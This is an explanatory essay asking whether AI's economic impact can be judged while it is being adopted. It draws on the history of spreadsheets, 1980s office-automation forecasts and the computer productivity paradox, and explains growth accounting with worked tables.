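# Can AI's Transformative Impact Be Judged Now or Only in Hindsight? The Comparison with Spreadsheets and Earlier Technologies

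## What is being judged, and why the date of the judgement matters

Since late 2022, when chatbots built on large language models reached the general public, economists, companies and governments have disagreed about how much artificial intelligence (AI) is changing work and the economy. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about whether anyone can judge such a technology while firms are still adopting it, or only years later. The electronic spreadsheet, which went on sale for personal computers in 1979, is a useful comparison because it also spread quickly through offices, and enough time has passed to check what people first said about it against what researchers later found.

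Many economists remain cautious about AI. Writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), a US research organisation, the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson judged that "we do not yet know for sure" how AI is affecting productivity. He accepted that case studies had found real gains in particular businesses, but he was unsure about the economy as a whole, where the technology is new and the measurements are poor. The answer therefore depends first on what "transformative" means, and then on when the judgement is made and whether it concerns particular businesses or the whole economy.

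### Two senses of "transformative"

Most economists and business writers use "transformative" in its ordinary sense, to describe a technology that changes how much an economy produces, or how people organise its work, on the scale of electricity or the computer. So does the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a "normal" technology. Prospect magazine reported that he expects AI to be as transformative as electricity or the internet, neither of which forced a complete overhaul of law and politics.

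This sense rests on the idea of a general-purpose technology, one that most industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts it with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples. Syverson estimates that past cases added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. He thinks AI is plausibly the next one, though that is not certain. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, points out that a few sectors still account for much of AI's use, and that AI may matter mainly in those sectors.

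The stricter sense requires change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". AI risk researchers and some growth economists adopted this usage. Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal, as reported by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), set the threshold at growth in total factor productivity (explained below) of at least three to five times its historical average. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and the risk of AI catastrophe, requires machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, and concludes that by this standard the transformative economic impacts "are yet to come".

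People easily confuse the two senses. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky wrote for, later complained that most people who came across its definition misunderstood it, partly because "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes separate terms. It reserves "transformative" for change on the scale of electricity, and calls change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution "radically transformative". It uses "narrowly transformative" for technologies that permanently alter one domain, as nuclear weapons altered war. Someone can therefore consistently deny that AI is radically transformative and agree that it will matter as much as electricity did.

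### Four levels of impact

A researcher can look for AI's effects in a single task, a firm, an occupation or a national economy, and a gain at one level may not appear at the next.

Speeding up one task may not make a firm more productive, because workers have other tasks that take as long as before. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas gives the example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for reviews and sit in meetings. If coding takes 12 hours of a 40-hour week, doubling its speed frees six hours, or 15 percent of the week. The firm gains nothing if the developer spends those hours waiting for a colleague. Experiments can also overstate a tool's benefits, because researchers often train the participants and tell them to use it, while many workers get neither the training nor the instruction.

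Even the direction of AI's effect on an occupation is uncertain. Doubling productivity would halve the staff a firm needed only if its output stayed fixed, which seldom happens. As Syverson explains, lower costs bring lower prices, and customers then buy more, so the number of jobs may fall, hold steady or rise. Much depends on whether AI replaces a given kind of worker or makes that worker more useful. There may also be no visible effect. Imas summarises a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard in which some workers reported saving more than an hour a day, but records two years after ChatGPT's launch showed no effect on earnings or hours.

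Changes within a firm or occupation may also fail to show up in the national economy. Sytsma notes that improvements at individual firms raise economy-wide productivity only if they spread to other firms or if labor and capital move to the most efficient ones. Kishtainy cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam brought Britain little growth before 1830 because the industries using it were still a small part of the economy. An occupation can also shrink without reducing total employment if other sectors take on the workers.

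The national productivity figure can also rise for reasons other than technology. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies notes in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that output per hour rises when firms produce more, or when they produce the same amount after laying off surplus staff.

To estimate AI's effect on the whole economy from task-level gains, economists roughly multiply the share of the economy that AI affects by the average saving in that share. The result is very sensitive to the average saving. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu with one based on usage data published by the AI company Anthropic. Both put AI's reach at roughly 18 to 20 percent of wages, but laboratory experiments gave speed-ups of 1.2 to 1.6 times, while the usage data gave 9 to 12 times.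 The final estimates differed by a factor of about 16, from 0.06 to around 1 percentage point of growth a year. The lower figure would be too small to notice, while the higher would be the largest US productivity surge since the 1990s.

### How economists split up growth

Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. It is the easiest measure to compile and the one most often in the news. But it rises whenever workers get more equipment, even if no one has found a better way of working. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labor and capital combined, and economists generally treat it as the best available proxy for technological progress.

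Nobody observes total factor productivity directly. Economists calculate it by growth accounting, which splits the growth of output into the part due to labor, the part due to capital and a remainder. The rule is short:

*contribution of an input = its share of income × its growth rate*

The share of income serves as the weight because, in a competitive market, what firms pay for an input roughly matches what it adds to output. Take an invented economy whose output grows by 3 percent in a year:

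| | Share of income | Growth rate | Contribution to output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor (hours worked) | 60% | 1% | 0.6 points |
| Capital | 40% | 4% | 1.6 points |
| Total factor productivity | – | – | 0.8 points (the remainder) |

Hours grew by 1 percent, so labor productivity grew by about 2 percent. Capital deepening, meaning more or better equipment and software per hour worked, contributed 1.2 points of that growth. This is capital's 40 percent share multiplied by the 3 points by which capital outgrew hours. Total factor productivity contributed the other 0.8 points.

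The rule also applies to a single kind of capital. If computers earn 1 percent of all income and their stock grows by 20 percent, they contribute 0.2 percentage points to growth. A young technology can spread quickly and still add little to total growth, because its share of income is small.

Total factor productivity growth is a remainder, so it absorbs every error in the other figures. If statisticians later revised output growth in the example from 3 percent to 3.5, total factor productivity growth would rise from 0.8 percent to 1.3, an increase of more than half. The remainder also includes factors other than technology. Reed College's *Case of the Day*, a teaching text, lists economies of scale, workers moving out of overstaffed farms, changes in environmental regulation and the weather.

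The passing of time does not remove the difficulty either. The same text reproduces three well-known estimates of US total factor productivity growth in the postwar boom. Edward Denison put it at 1.66 percent a year for 1948 to 1973, Dale Jorgenson at 0.92 percent for the same years, and Angus Maddison at 0.77 percent for 1950 to 1973. Their methods differed, and decades of hindsight did not reconcile the estimates. The stricter definition of transformative AI has the same problem, since five times Maddison's figure is just under 4 percent a year and five times Denison's is more than 8 percent.

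Growth accounting also leaves out what would have happened without the technology. Without computers, firms in the invented economy would have spent the money on other equipment, so the loss of growth would have been smaller than 0.2 points. But if computers also allowed firms to reorganise their work, the loss would have been larger, because the arithmetic assigns that gain to total factor productivity and not to computers.

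Researchers can build a good counterfactual for a task by giving the tool to some people at random and withholding it from others. For firms and occupations, they have to look for comparable cases that adopted the tool later or used it less. For a whole country, they have hardly any comparable cases. This is largely why evidence on tasks arrives first and is the most secure, and why the effect on the national economy, which people most want to know about, takes the longest to settle.

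### Why a verdict may have to wait

The simplest reason to delay judgement is that the data are late or wrong. Statistical agencies revise their first estimates, sometimes by enough to change the conclusion. Imas at first held that the gains from experiments had not reached the national statistics, but wrote in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the figures for past quarters, that they were beginning to. Luck, using later data, still said "that verdict is not in".

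Some errors remain after every revision because they come from accounting conventions. When a company pays staff to put up an office building, statisticians count the building as output, but Syverson notes that when it pays them to redesign the organisation around AI, statisticians usually count only the cost. Gross domestic product also largely misses digital services that people use for free, as shown in work by Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz that Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek cite in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*.

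Another reason is that the effects may not have happened yet, in which case better statistics would not help. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, but according to Sytsma productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their plants. An observer in 1900 with perfect figures would have correctly found little effect, but would have been wrong to treat that finding as a forecast. The two problems can be hard to tell apart. During the productivity paradox of the 1970s and 1980s, firms spent heavily on computers while measured productivity grew slowly, and economists argued over whether the gains had gone unmeasured or had not occurred.

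Another kind of verdict depends on later events for its meaning, a feature the philosopher Arthur Danto found in historical description generally. Karnofsky's more detailed definition covers AI able to develop, unaided, a technology that "ultimately becomes widely credited" with driving a new industrial revolution. No measurement taken at the time could establish that. Open Philanthropy adds that the Industrial Revolution's eventual impact may have been almost guaranteed by 1810, before most of it had occurred. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definitions raise a milder form of the same difficulty because they depend on change being practically irreversible, and people mostly learn whether a change is irreversible by trying to undo it.

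This last obstacle depends partly on the choice of test. Karnofsky's definition can also be met by AI that can do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. That would be hard to check, but one could check it as soon as such AI existed, without waiting for historians.

### What waiting costs

Waiting for a better judgement is often unwise, as David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can still steer a technology but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Control becomes harder because people and institutions arrange their habits around the technology, and because, as *Social Control of Technological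 Risks* puts it, groups with an interest in keeping the technology grow up around it. The QWERTY keyboard is a harmless example. Office workers still use its layout, which dates from an 1878 typewriter patent.

Judging too early can also do harm. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares the US Congress's budget forecasts, included a productivity gain from AI in its baseline for the first time. Luck estimates that if the recent rise in productivity growth proves temporary, the error could add about $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over ten years.

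Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct later, rather than simply earlier action by governments. For instance, he favoured keeping several technical options open and building many small installations instead of a few huge ones. That advice suits a period when a technology's impact is still uncertain, because it limits the damage from a wrong judgement. Genus and Stirling also draw from his work the point that, early in a technology's life, people may know little about the technology itself but a good deal about the class of decisions it belongs to. This bears on the comparison with spreadsheets, though how much people can learn about AI from earlier office technology depends on how closely the cases match and how reliable the early judgements were last time.

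## 1979 to 1986: what people said about spreadsheets when they were new

Until 1979 a spreadsheet was normally a piece of paper. Power explains in *A Brief History of Spreadsheets* that accountants had worked for hundreds of years on large sheets ruled into columns. A sheet might have a column for each month and a row for each kind of income or expense. Most of the figures depended on other figures, so one correction could make a large part of the sheet wrong. Alabama Public Radio's *Episode 606 Spreadsheets* describes accountants who taped several sheets together and then spent a whole day erasing and refilling boxes after one small change.

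### What VisiCalc changed

Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, ran into this problem in the spring of 1978, when his class had to project the financial consequences of a company takeover. He wanted to put the sheet on a personal computer. Steven Levy's *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* (Harper's magazine, 1984) reported that Bricklin's teachers thought he was wasting his time, because managers had secretaries, accountants and data-processing departments for that sort of work, and personal computers looked like toys. Bricklin and a programmer friend, Bob Frankston, went ahead anyway. Their program, VisiCalc (short for "visible calculator"), came out for the Apple II computer on October 17, 1979.

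Strategic Finance's *The VisiCalc Dawn* notes that several people had built working electronic spreadsheets on mainframe computers in the 1960s, before VisiCalc. But a manager who wanted a financial model from a mainframe had to ask the data-processing staff for it, while VisiCalc ran on a desktop computer and required no programming.

VisiCalc kept the accountant's grid and let each cell hold a number or a formula that referred to other cells. When the user changed one cell, the program recalculated every cell that depended on it. *Bringing Design to Software* points out that the intermediate steps stayed hidden unless the user chose to look at them.

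The owner of a hypothetical shop is planning the year and expects sales of $10,000 in January, rising by $200 each month. Goods cost 60 percent of sales, and rent is $2,500 a month. The owner then decides that a monthly rise of $100 is more realistic. The table shows the old and new figures in dollars, leaving out March to November.

| | January | February | December | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
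| Sales | 10,000 | 10,200 → 10,100 | 12,200 → 11,100 | 133,200 → 126,600 |
| Cost of goods | 6,000 | 6,120 → 6,060 | 7,320 → 6,660 | 79,920 → 75,960 |
| Rent | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 30,000 |
| Profit | 1,500 | 1,580 → 1,540 | 2,380 → 1,940 | 23,280 → 20,640 |

On paper, the owner has to work out new sales for eleven months, then eleven new costs, eleven new profits and three new totals. That makes 36 figures, and a mistake in March's sales carries through to December.

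On a computer, the owner types the monthly rise once, in its own cell. The cell for February's sales holds the formula *January's sales + monthly rise*, March's holds *February's sales + monthly rise*, and so on. Each cost cell multiplies that month's sales by 0.6, and each profit cell subtracts cost and rent from sales. When the owner changes the rise from 200 to 100, the spreadsheet updates all 36 figures. Entering the formulas for the first version still takes some time. The large time saving comes with the second and third guesses, each of which would require working out another 36 figures on paper.

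### Prices and sales

Some people saw the commercial promise early. Quartz's *Dan Bricklin invented the spreadsheet—but don't hold that against him* reports that the analyst Ben Rosen, who had an early copy, thought VisiCalc "could well become one of the largest-selling personal computer programs ever". Steve Jobs later credited VisiCalc with the success of the Apple II.

By late 1984, according to Levy, VisiCalc had sold more than 700,000 copies, and Americans were buying over a million spreadsheet programs a year, worth more than $250 million. VisiCalc and Microsoft's Multiplan each cost less than $200. Lotus 1-2-3, a more powerful rival that could also turn figures into graphs, cost $500. The computer was the main expense, at about $3,000.

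Lotus went public in 1983, less than a year after shipping the first copy of 1-2-3. Demand exceeded its planners' expectations. "Our own projections were violated on a daily basis," Ezra Gottheil, who planned the company's products, told Levy. In 1985 Lotus bought VisiCalc's maker and stopped selling the older program. Microsoft launched Excel the same year, and its spreadsheet software is now on more than a billion computers, according to Strategic Finance.

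### What users could check at once

The easiest claim to check was that spreadsheets made calculations faster. Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati with 40 to 50 clients, mostly small businesses, told Levy about reworking a client's billing plan when the interest rate changed from 15 to 18 percent. On paper he "would work for twenty hours", but with a spreadsheet he needed 15 minutes. Gottheil told a story about another accountant, who finished a rush job in an hour or two, left it on his desk for two days and then sent it by courier. The client, who judged the job by how long it used to take, praised him for working overtime.

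Jackson could confirm his figure with a clock, but it is weak evidence about accountants in general. It covers only his recalculation, not the rest of his work, and Levy found his examples among enthusiasts. Part of the old twenty hours was also spent having an employee check each sum. A spreadsheet does the sums correctly, but someone still has to check the formulas, and Mitch Kapor, the chairman of Lotus, admitted that a person looking at the finished results could not tell what the formulas were.

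The best contemporary survey of offices as a whole is *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), which the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for the US Congress. The agency's staff found the same estimate, a 15 percent time saving, in many organisations' automation plans and cost studies. They accepted that the savings were real but saw no way to validate the figures or combine them across organisations. So people in 1985 could know that computers saved time on particular tasks, but not how much time they saved in a typical office.

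Users also noticed that they were asking more what-if questions. Archie Barrett, who worked on budgets for the House Armed Services Committee, told Levy that there had once been barely enough time to add up the totals, but that he could now ask what would happen if the government ordered fewer tanks. Allen Sneider, a Boston accountant and one of the first professionals to use VisiCalc, still spoke of "the what-if game" in a broadcast carried by the public radio station WFAE (2015).

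People could see control over information shift within a single company. At Connecticut Mutual, an insurer, the chief financial officer had been asking his experts for figures they struggled to produce. He took an Apple and a copy of VisiCalc home for a weekend and showed them the answer on Monday. A colleague told Levy that the following week "they all came down to learn VisiCalc – fast".

### What nobody could yet check

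Levy drew much larger conclusions from such stories. He wrote that the spreadsheet was breaking down hierarchies in large companies and weakening their data-processing departments, and he compared its likely effect to that of double-entry bookkeeping in the Renaissance. Kapor preferred to compare it to the transcontinental railroad. Both men were describing all of American business five years after VisiCalc appeared, and Levy's evidence was a set of interviews. He had good grounds for saying that power had shifted at Connecticut Mutual, but finding out whether large companies in general had become less hierarchical would have required following many of them for years.

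Whether spreadsheets led to better decisions was even harder to judge. One of Sneider's clients wanted to know whether to pay $12 million for a factory that made artificial turf. He and Sneider built a model that showed the effect of changing wages, stock levels, mortgage rates and much else. The client decided against the purchase, and the factory's employees bought it instead. He may have been right, but the model could not show how the factory would have done under his ownership. Dick York, a property investor in California, sold buildings as soon as his spreadsheet showed that they were not bringing in money. He was pleased with the results, though he could not know what those buildings would have earned if he had kept them.

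Levy admired spreadsheets but had serious doubts about them, mainly that people would forget how much a model leaves out. He retold the story of a restaurant owner who ran fifteen scenarios and found that a money market fund would pay nearly as well as his restaurant, but kept the restaurant because he loved it. Levy thought a corporate executive with the same figures would be less free to ignore them. Frankston had also noticed this pressure, saying that people who would once have guessed now "feel obligated to run the numbers". Levy feared that this would encourage hostile takeovers and cuts to pensions, because it is easier to put the gains from them into a spreadsheet than the misery they cause.

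Levy also worried about hidden assumptions. A company that wants a loan can assume that a 5 percent price rise will cut its sales by 1 percent, when the evidence suggests 6 percent, and the spreadsheet will look just as authoritative. Kapor knew of a venture capital firm that expected such manipulation and ran a second model to correct for it. Honest mistakes could also cost a lot of money. In August 1984 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Texas oil and gas company had fired several executives after a faulty spreadsheet model cost it millions of dollars in an acquisition. Levy could show that such errors happened, but researchers didn't find out how common they were until much later.

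### Forecasts for office jobs

Official and academic forecasters rarely wrote about spreadsheets specifically. They studied "office automation", which also covered word processors, computer networks and machines that read printed text, so their predictions apply to spreadsheets only as part of that group.

They also knew that an earlier warning had proved wrong. When computers entered American offices in the mid-1950s, some experts predicted that large numbers of clerks would lose their jobs, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technological change and employment* (1987) records that clerical employment kept rising for three decades. The Office of Technology Assessment was not reassured, because it thought the economy had changed too much for the comparison to hold. There was also little direct evidence. GAO (1982), the audit office of Congress, looked for recent comprehensive studies of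 what happened to workers displaced by automation, found none, and relied instead on a study of 44 New York typesetters.

The most optimistic forecast came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which in 1984 projected strong growth up to 1995 for clerks and managers, and even stronger growth for accountants. The Bureau mostly estimated how fast each industry would grow and assumed that its mix of occupations would stay roughly the same, with some adjustments by Bureau staff. Although VisiCalc had been on sale for five years, the Bureau assumed "no technological changes or developments that will affect employment in this occupation" for accountants. It did expect computers to slow the growth of bookkeeping jobs, but thought that a rising volume of business would make up for this.

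The Office of Technology Assessment argued that this method greatly underestimated the effect of new technology. It forecast that office jobs would grow more slowly, peak in the 1990s and then decline, though it called this "by no means certain". It expected clerks to lose the most, especially those who typed data into computers. It also expected companies to need fewer lower-level managers, because there would be fewer clerks to supervise and software would take over some routine management tasks. Professional jobs, including accounting, seemed safer. The agency admitted that many firms had so far hired more people after automating, which it attributed to the disruption of changing over.

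Leontief and Duchin, two economists at New York University, published the most detailed forecast as a report in 1984 and a book in 1986. Wassily Leontief had won the Nobel Prize for input-output analysis, which traces what each industry buys from the others. They estimated how much labor each industry would need as computers spread, and compared the result with a hypothetical economy in which automation stopped in 1980. In their faster scenario, the economy of 2000 would need 45 percent fewer clerks and 41 percent fewer managers than the hypothetical one, but 21.5 percent more professionals. Total employment still rose by 76 percent between 1978 and 2000 in that scenario, against 98 percent without further automation. Leontief and Duchin did not expect dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy managed the transition, but they worried that displaced clerks and managers would lack the skills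 for the new jobs.

A team at the Georgia Institute of Technology looked only at banking and insurance. It expected clerical jobs in 2000 to be 10 percent below their 1980 level in banks and 22 percent below it in insurance companies.

In *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, Hunt and Hunt (1986) reviewed these forecasts for a federal employment commission and rejected the gloomier ones. They found "no persuasive evidence" that clerical jobs would decline significantly, and expected them to grow at or slightly below the average rate. They traced Leontief and Duchin's assumption that word processors would cut typing time by 80 percent to a short, unsigned article in a trade magazine.

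| Forecast | Clerks | Accountants | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official projection, 1982 to 1995 | Up 24 to 29% | Up 38 to 44% | Up 26 to 31% |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1985 to 2000 | Heaviest losses, above all in data entry | No separate forecast; professionals less affected than clerks | Slower growth or decline, mainly at lower levels |
| Leontief and Duchin, for 2000, compared with no automation after 1980 | 45% fewer | No separate figure; 21.5% more professionals | 41% fewer |
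| Georgia Institute of Technology, 1980 to 2000 | Down 10% in banking, 22% in insurance | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hunt and Hunt, following decade | Average growth or slightly less | Not covered | Not covered |

The forecasters agreed that a given amount of office work would take fewer hours, but disagreed about how much more of it people would want once it became cheaper. Leontief and Duchin assumed, for example, that by 2000 a unit of secretarial work would need only 45 percent of the labor it had needed in 1977. On that assumption, the number of secretaries would hold steady only if the amount of secretarial work grew to 2.2 times its 1977 level.

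Hunt and Hunt thought growth of this kind was quite possible, because customers would buy more as prices fell, and companies would ask for more drafts, more reports and more up-to-date figures when each one cost so little. They complained that Leontief and Duchin had combined a technological revolution with a forecast of demand that took no account of it. The Office of Technology Assessment objected that the same study ignored imports and so exaggerated how many jobs economic growth would create at home. The agency conceded that nobody could yet measure the balance between labor saved and new demand, and called any estimate a "judgment call".

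Past data could not settle the argument either. Hunt and Hunt calculated that the United States had added about 4 million clerical jobs between 1972 and 1982, and that about 3 million of them came from the growth of the whole economy. Within each finance industry, clerks had begun to make up a smaller share of the staff, which Hunt and Hunt took as a sign of automation, but the sector was growing so fast that it still employed more of them. Banks and insurers had also invested far more than usual in equipment for 15 years, yet the official figures showed no matching rise in their productivity, which Hunt and Hunt called a puzzle and could not explain.

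## 1987 to 1995: computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics

Economists soon saw the same puzzle in the whole economy that Hunt and Hunt had seen in banks and insurers. Robert Solow stated it most famously in *We'd better watch out* (1987), a newspaper review of a book about American manufacturing: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The line was an aside, not a research finding. But Solow had pioneered growth accounting in the 1950s and won the Nobel Prize in economics a few months after the review appeared, and economists have quoted the line ever since.

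The statistics Solow had in mind showed a slowdown in productivity growth. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, gives US labor productivity growth as 2.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.1 percent afterwards. At the earlier rate, output per hour doubles in about 24 years; at the later rate, it takes about 63. Total factor productivity growth fell from 1.9 percent to 0.2 percent. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports a similar drop in labor productivity growth, from 3.4 percent before 1973 to 1.2 percent from 1979 to 1997. Productivity growth slowed in most other industrialised countries too.

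Meanwhile, computers were spreading fast. *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (Krueger, 1991) cites a survey in which fewer than 10 percent of American workplaces had a personal computer in 1984 and more than 35 percent had one in 1989.

Many people had hoped that computers would end the productivity slowdown. They were confusing the question of whether computers were raising productivity with the question of why productivity growth had fallen in 1973, six years before VisiCalc went on sale. The economist Zvi Griliches, whom Triplett quotes, thought the slowdown was a real problem "but not a computer problem". If it had another cause, growth might have been even slower without computers.

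Triplett also doubted that people could judge productivity growth from the number of new things they saw around them. Growth is a percentage, so an economy that already has many products needs more and more new ones to keep growing at the same rate. The number of products in a typical American grocery store roughly quadrupled between 1948 and 1972, from 2,200 to 9,000. Stores kept adding products over the next two decades, but the percentage rate of increase fell.

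### The case against computers

By 1990 several studies seemed to show that companies were wasting their money on computers. The Economist concluded that year that computers did not boost productivity, "at least not most of the time". *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993) reviewed this research. Gary Loveman had estimated that computers added roughly nothing to output in 60 manufacturing business units. Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt used government data on all of US manufacturing and found that an extra dollar spent on information technology brought in about 80 cents. Paul Strassmann found no connection between computer spending and return on investment at 38 service companies.

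Stephen Roach of the investment bank Morgan Stanley attributed the weak productivity growth to office work. He calculated that output per production worker had risen by 16.9 percent between the mid-1970s and 1986, while output per "information worker" had fallen by 6.6 percent, even though companies had given information workers most of the new equipment.

Brynjolfsson thought Roach's comparison was misleading. Suppose a company buys software that plans its deliveries, hires one clerk to run it and no longer needs two of its truck drivers. The company has become more productive, but it now has more office workers for the same output, so output per office worker falls. The other studies had weaknesses that their authors admitted, mainly small samples and unreliable price data. Brynjolfsson warned that the lack of evidence for productivity gains from computers did not necessarily mean there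 were none.

### Four explanations

He sorted the possible explanations into mismeasurement, lags, redistribution and mismanagement. If the explanation was mismeasurement or lags, computers were worth buying, but researchers had used the wrong figures or looked too early. If it was redistribution or mismanagement, the economy as a whole had gained little, and it remained to be explained why companies kept buying computers.

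Managers said they bought computers to improve quality, variety, speed and customer service, the things productivity statistics measure worst. Cash machines let bank customers get money at midnight, but the bank's measured output may fall because customers write fewer checks. A clothing company that uses computers to offer more colors and sizes may look less productive than one that makes only one kind of shirt. Martin Baily and Robert Gordon's corrections to the official figures for finance, insurance and real estate added 2.3 percentage points a year to the sector's measured productivity growth between 1973 and 1987.

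Bad measurement can explain the slowdown, however, only if it got worse after computers arrived, since an equal error in both periods would leave the slowdown in place. Sceptics also pointed out that service had got worse in many businesses, and wondered how much anyone gained from six dozen brands of breakfast cereal. The best test would be to recount output in a few industries using physical quantities and proper adjustments for quality. If mismeasurement was the explanation, the recount should reveal the missing gains, and the gap should have been widest where output is hardest to count. Loveman's result is some evidence against this explanation, because he studied manufacturing, where output is easier to measure than in services, although he too had to rely on dollar values and price indexes.

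The gains from computers may have been missing from the statistics because companies need years to learn how to use a new technology. Many executives expected to wait as long as five years for their computer spending to pay off, and Brynjolfsson and his colleagues had found that the largest organisational effects came after two or three. The economic historian Paul David drew the same lesson from the slow conversion of factories to electric motors. A researcher could test this explanation by following the same companies to see whether their returns rose with the time since they bought the equipment. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt later did this with 600 large firms in *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, and found larger returns over several years than over one. In 1993 the evidence was much thinner, and without a limit on the length of the lag, the explanation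 could fit any run of disappointing figures.

Computer spending may have been profitable for individual buyers without raising total output. A trader who gets a crop forecast before anyone else can make a fortune without increasing the harvest. Companies also used computers for market research and to win customers from one another. If this redistribution explained the missing productivity gains, heavy spenders would have gained sales and profits at the expense of light spenders, while the industry as a whole produced no more than before. Redistribution cannot explain why Loveman found no gain inside individual business units, because the units with the most computers should then have done well.

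**Mismanagement.** Managers who couldn't measure the benefits of computers may have relied on outdated rules of thumb when buying them. Brynjolfsson's example is the rule that managers should gather all available information before making a decision, which made sense in 1960 but could leave a manager in the 1980s with more printouts than they could read. If mismanagement was the main problem, returns within companies should have been low even when measured well and after several years, and lowest where weak competition allowed waste. Roach believed that foreign competition led manufacturers to use computers better than service companies did. William Cron and Marion Sobol's study of 138 medical supply wholesalers found that the heaviest users of computers tended to perform either very well or very badly, which suggests that mismanagement was real but not universal.

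| Explanation | Measured return inside companies | Output of the whole industry | With more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismeasurement | Low where quality and variety matter most | Higher once the figures are corrected | No change without better statistics |
| Lags | Low at first, then high | Little gain at first, then more | Improves |
| Redistribution | High for heavy spenders, at their rivals' expense | No gain | No change |
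| Mismanagement | Low, even with good measurements | Little or no gain | Improves only if managers change their methods |

Brynjolfsson thought mismeasurement might account for most of the gap between what people expected of computers and what the studies found. But the explanations could all be true at once, and nobody in 1993 had the data to work out how much of the gap each one explained.

### How much could computers have added?

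A simpler possibility was that computers were still too small a part of the economy to make a visible difference. In a rough estimate, Brynjolfsson put the country's stock of information technology at about 10 percent of a year's national output. If that stock earned a return of 20 percent, it raised output by 2 percent. But companies had taken about 30 years to build it up, so the gain came to only about 0.06 percent a year. He added that, if computers were productive, their effect should soon show up in the national figures.

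In *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, Oliner and Sichel (1994) did the full growth accounting, multiplying computers' share of income by the growth rate of the computer stock.

Nobody observes the income share directly, because companies don't record how much of their revenue each machine brings in. Economists estimate it by assuming that computers earn the same return as any other investment once all their costs are covered:

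*income share of computers = (net return + depreciation + yearly fall in price) × value of the computer stock ÷ total income*

The terms in brackets add up to the gross return, which has to be very high for computers because they lose value so quickly. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) calculate this return for personal computers in 1997. They add a net return of about 4 percent, depreciation of about 30 percent and a price fall of 34 percent to get 68 percent. A $3,000 computer therefore had to bring in about $2,040 in a year to be as good an investment as an office building or a lathe.

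Even with such high gross returns, the income share was tiny. Triplett's summary of the 1994 results shows that computers made up 2.0 percent of the capital stock in 1993 and earned 0.9 percent of income. Their contribution to growth was correspondingly small:

| | 1970 to 1979 | 1980 to 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output, percent a year | 3.42 | 2.27 |
| Contribution of computers, percentage points | 0.09 | 0.21 |
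| Contribution of all information-processing equipment, percentage points | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Computers' contribution to growth more than doubled between the two periods, but total growth fell by more than one percentage point. Something else was reducing growth by much more than computers were adding. Labor productivity growth had dropped by 1.8 points after 1973. Because computers had an income share of only 0.9 percent, the stock of computers would have had to grow by 200 percent a year to add that much.

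Haimowitz (1998), in *Has the Surge in Computer Spending Fundamentally Changed the Economy?*, repeated the exercise with newer data for 1972 to 1996. The computer stock grew by an average of 35 percent a year, but its income share averaged only 0.89 percent, so it added 0.31 percentage points a year to growth. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, who measured capital differently, estimated 0.12 to 0.15 points for periods between 1979 and 1996.

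Oliner and Sichel tried several ways to raise the estimate. Including software and the people who worked with computers raised the contribution to 0.40 points for 1987 to 1993. Assuming that computers earned unusually high returns raised the figure for hardware alone from about 0.2 points to 0.3 or 0.4. In 2000, they wrote that there had been no puzzle, "just unrealistic expectations".

That goes a little too far. Their method assumes that computers earned a normal return, so it cannot show whether companies were using them well. It shows only that the national figures would have looked much the same either way. Triplett adds that growth accounting explains why *growth* was not higher. He understood Solow to be asking about total factor productivity, which the calculation treats as a separate item and does not explain.

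Still, the argument about size was sound and depended little on hindsight. An economist could have made a rough version of it in 1987, when it was already clear that computers were a small part of the capital stock. Later data changed the result only slightly. In their 2000 paper, Oliner and Sichel put hardware's contribution at about a quarter of a percentage point a year for 1974 to 1990.

### Gains inside companies

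An effect of two-tenths of a point is very hard to find in national data because so many other things move the economy by more than that. Computer spending varies widely between companies, so comparing them gives a better chance of seeing an effect. Brynjolfsson and Hitt did this in a study that went through several versions. The 1994 version, *Computers and Economic Growth*, used data from 1988 to 1992 on 367 large American firms that together produced about $1.8 trillion of output a year.

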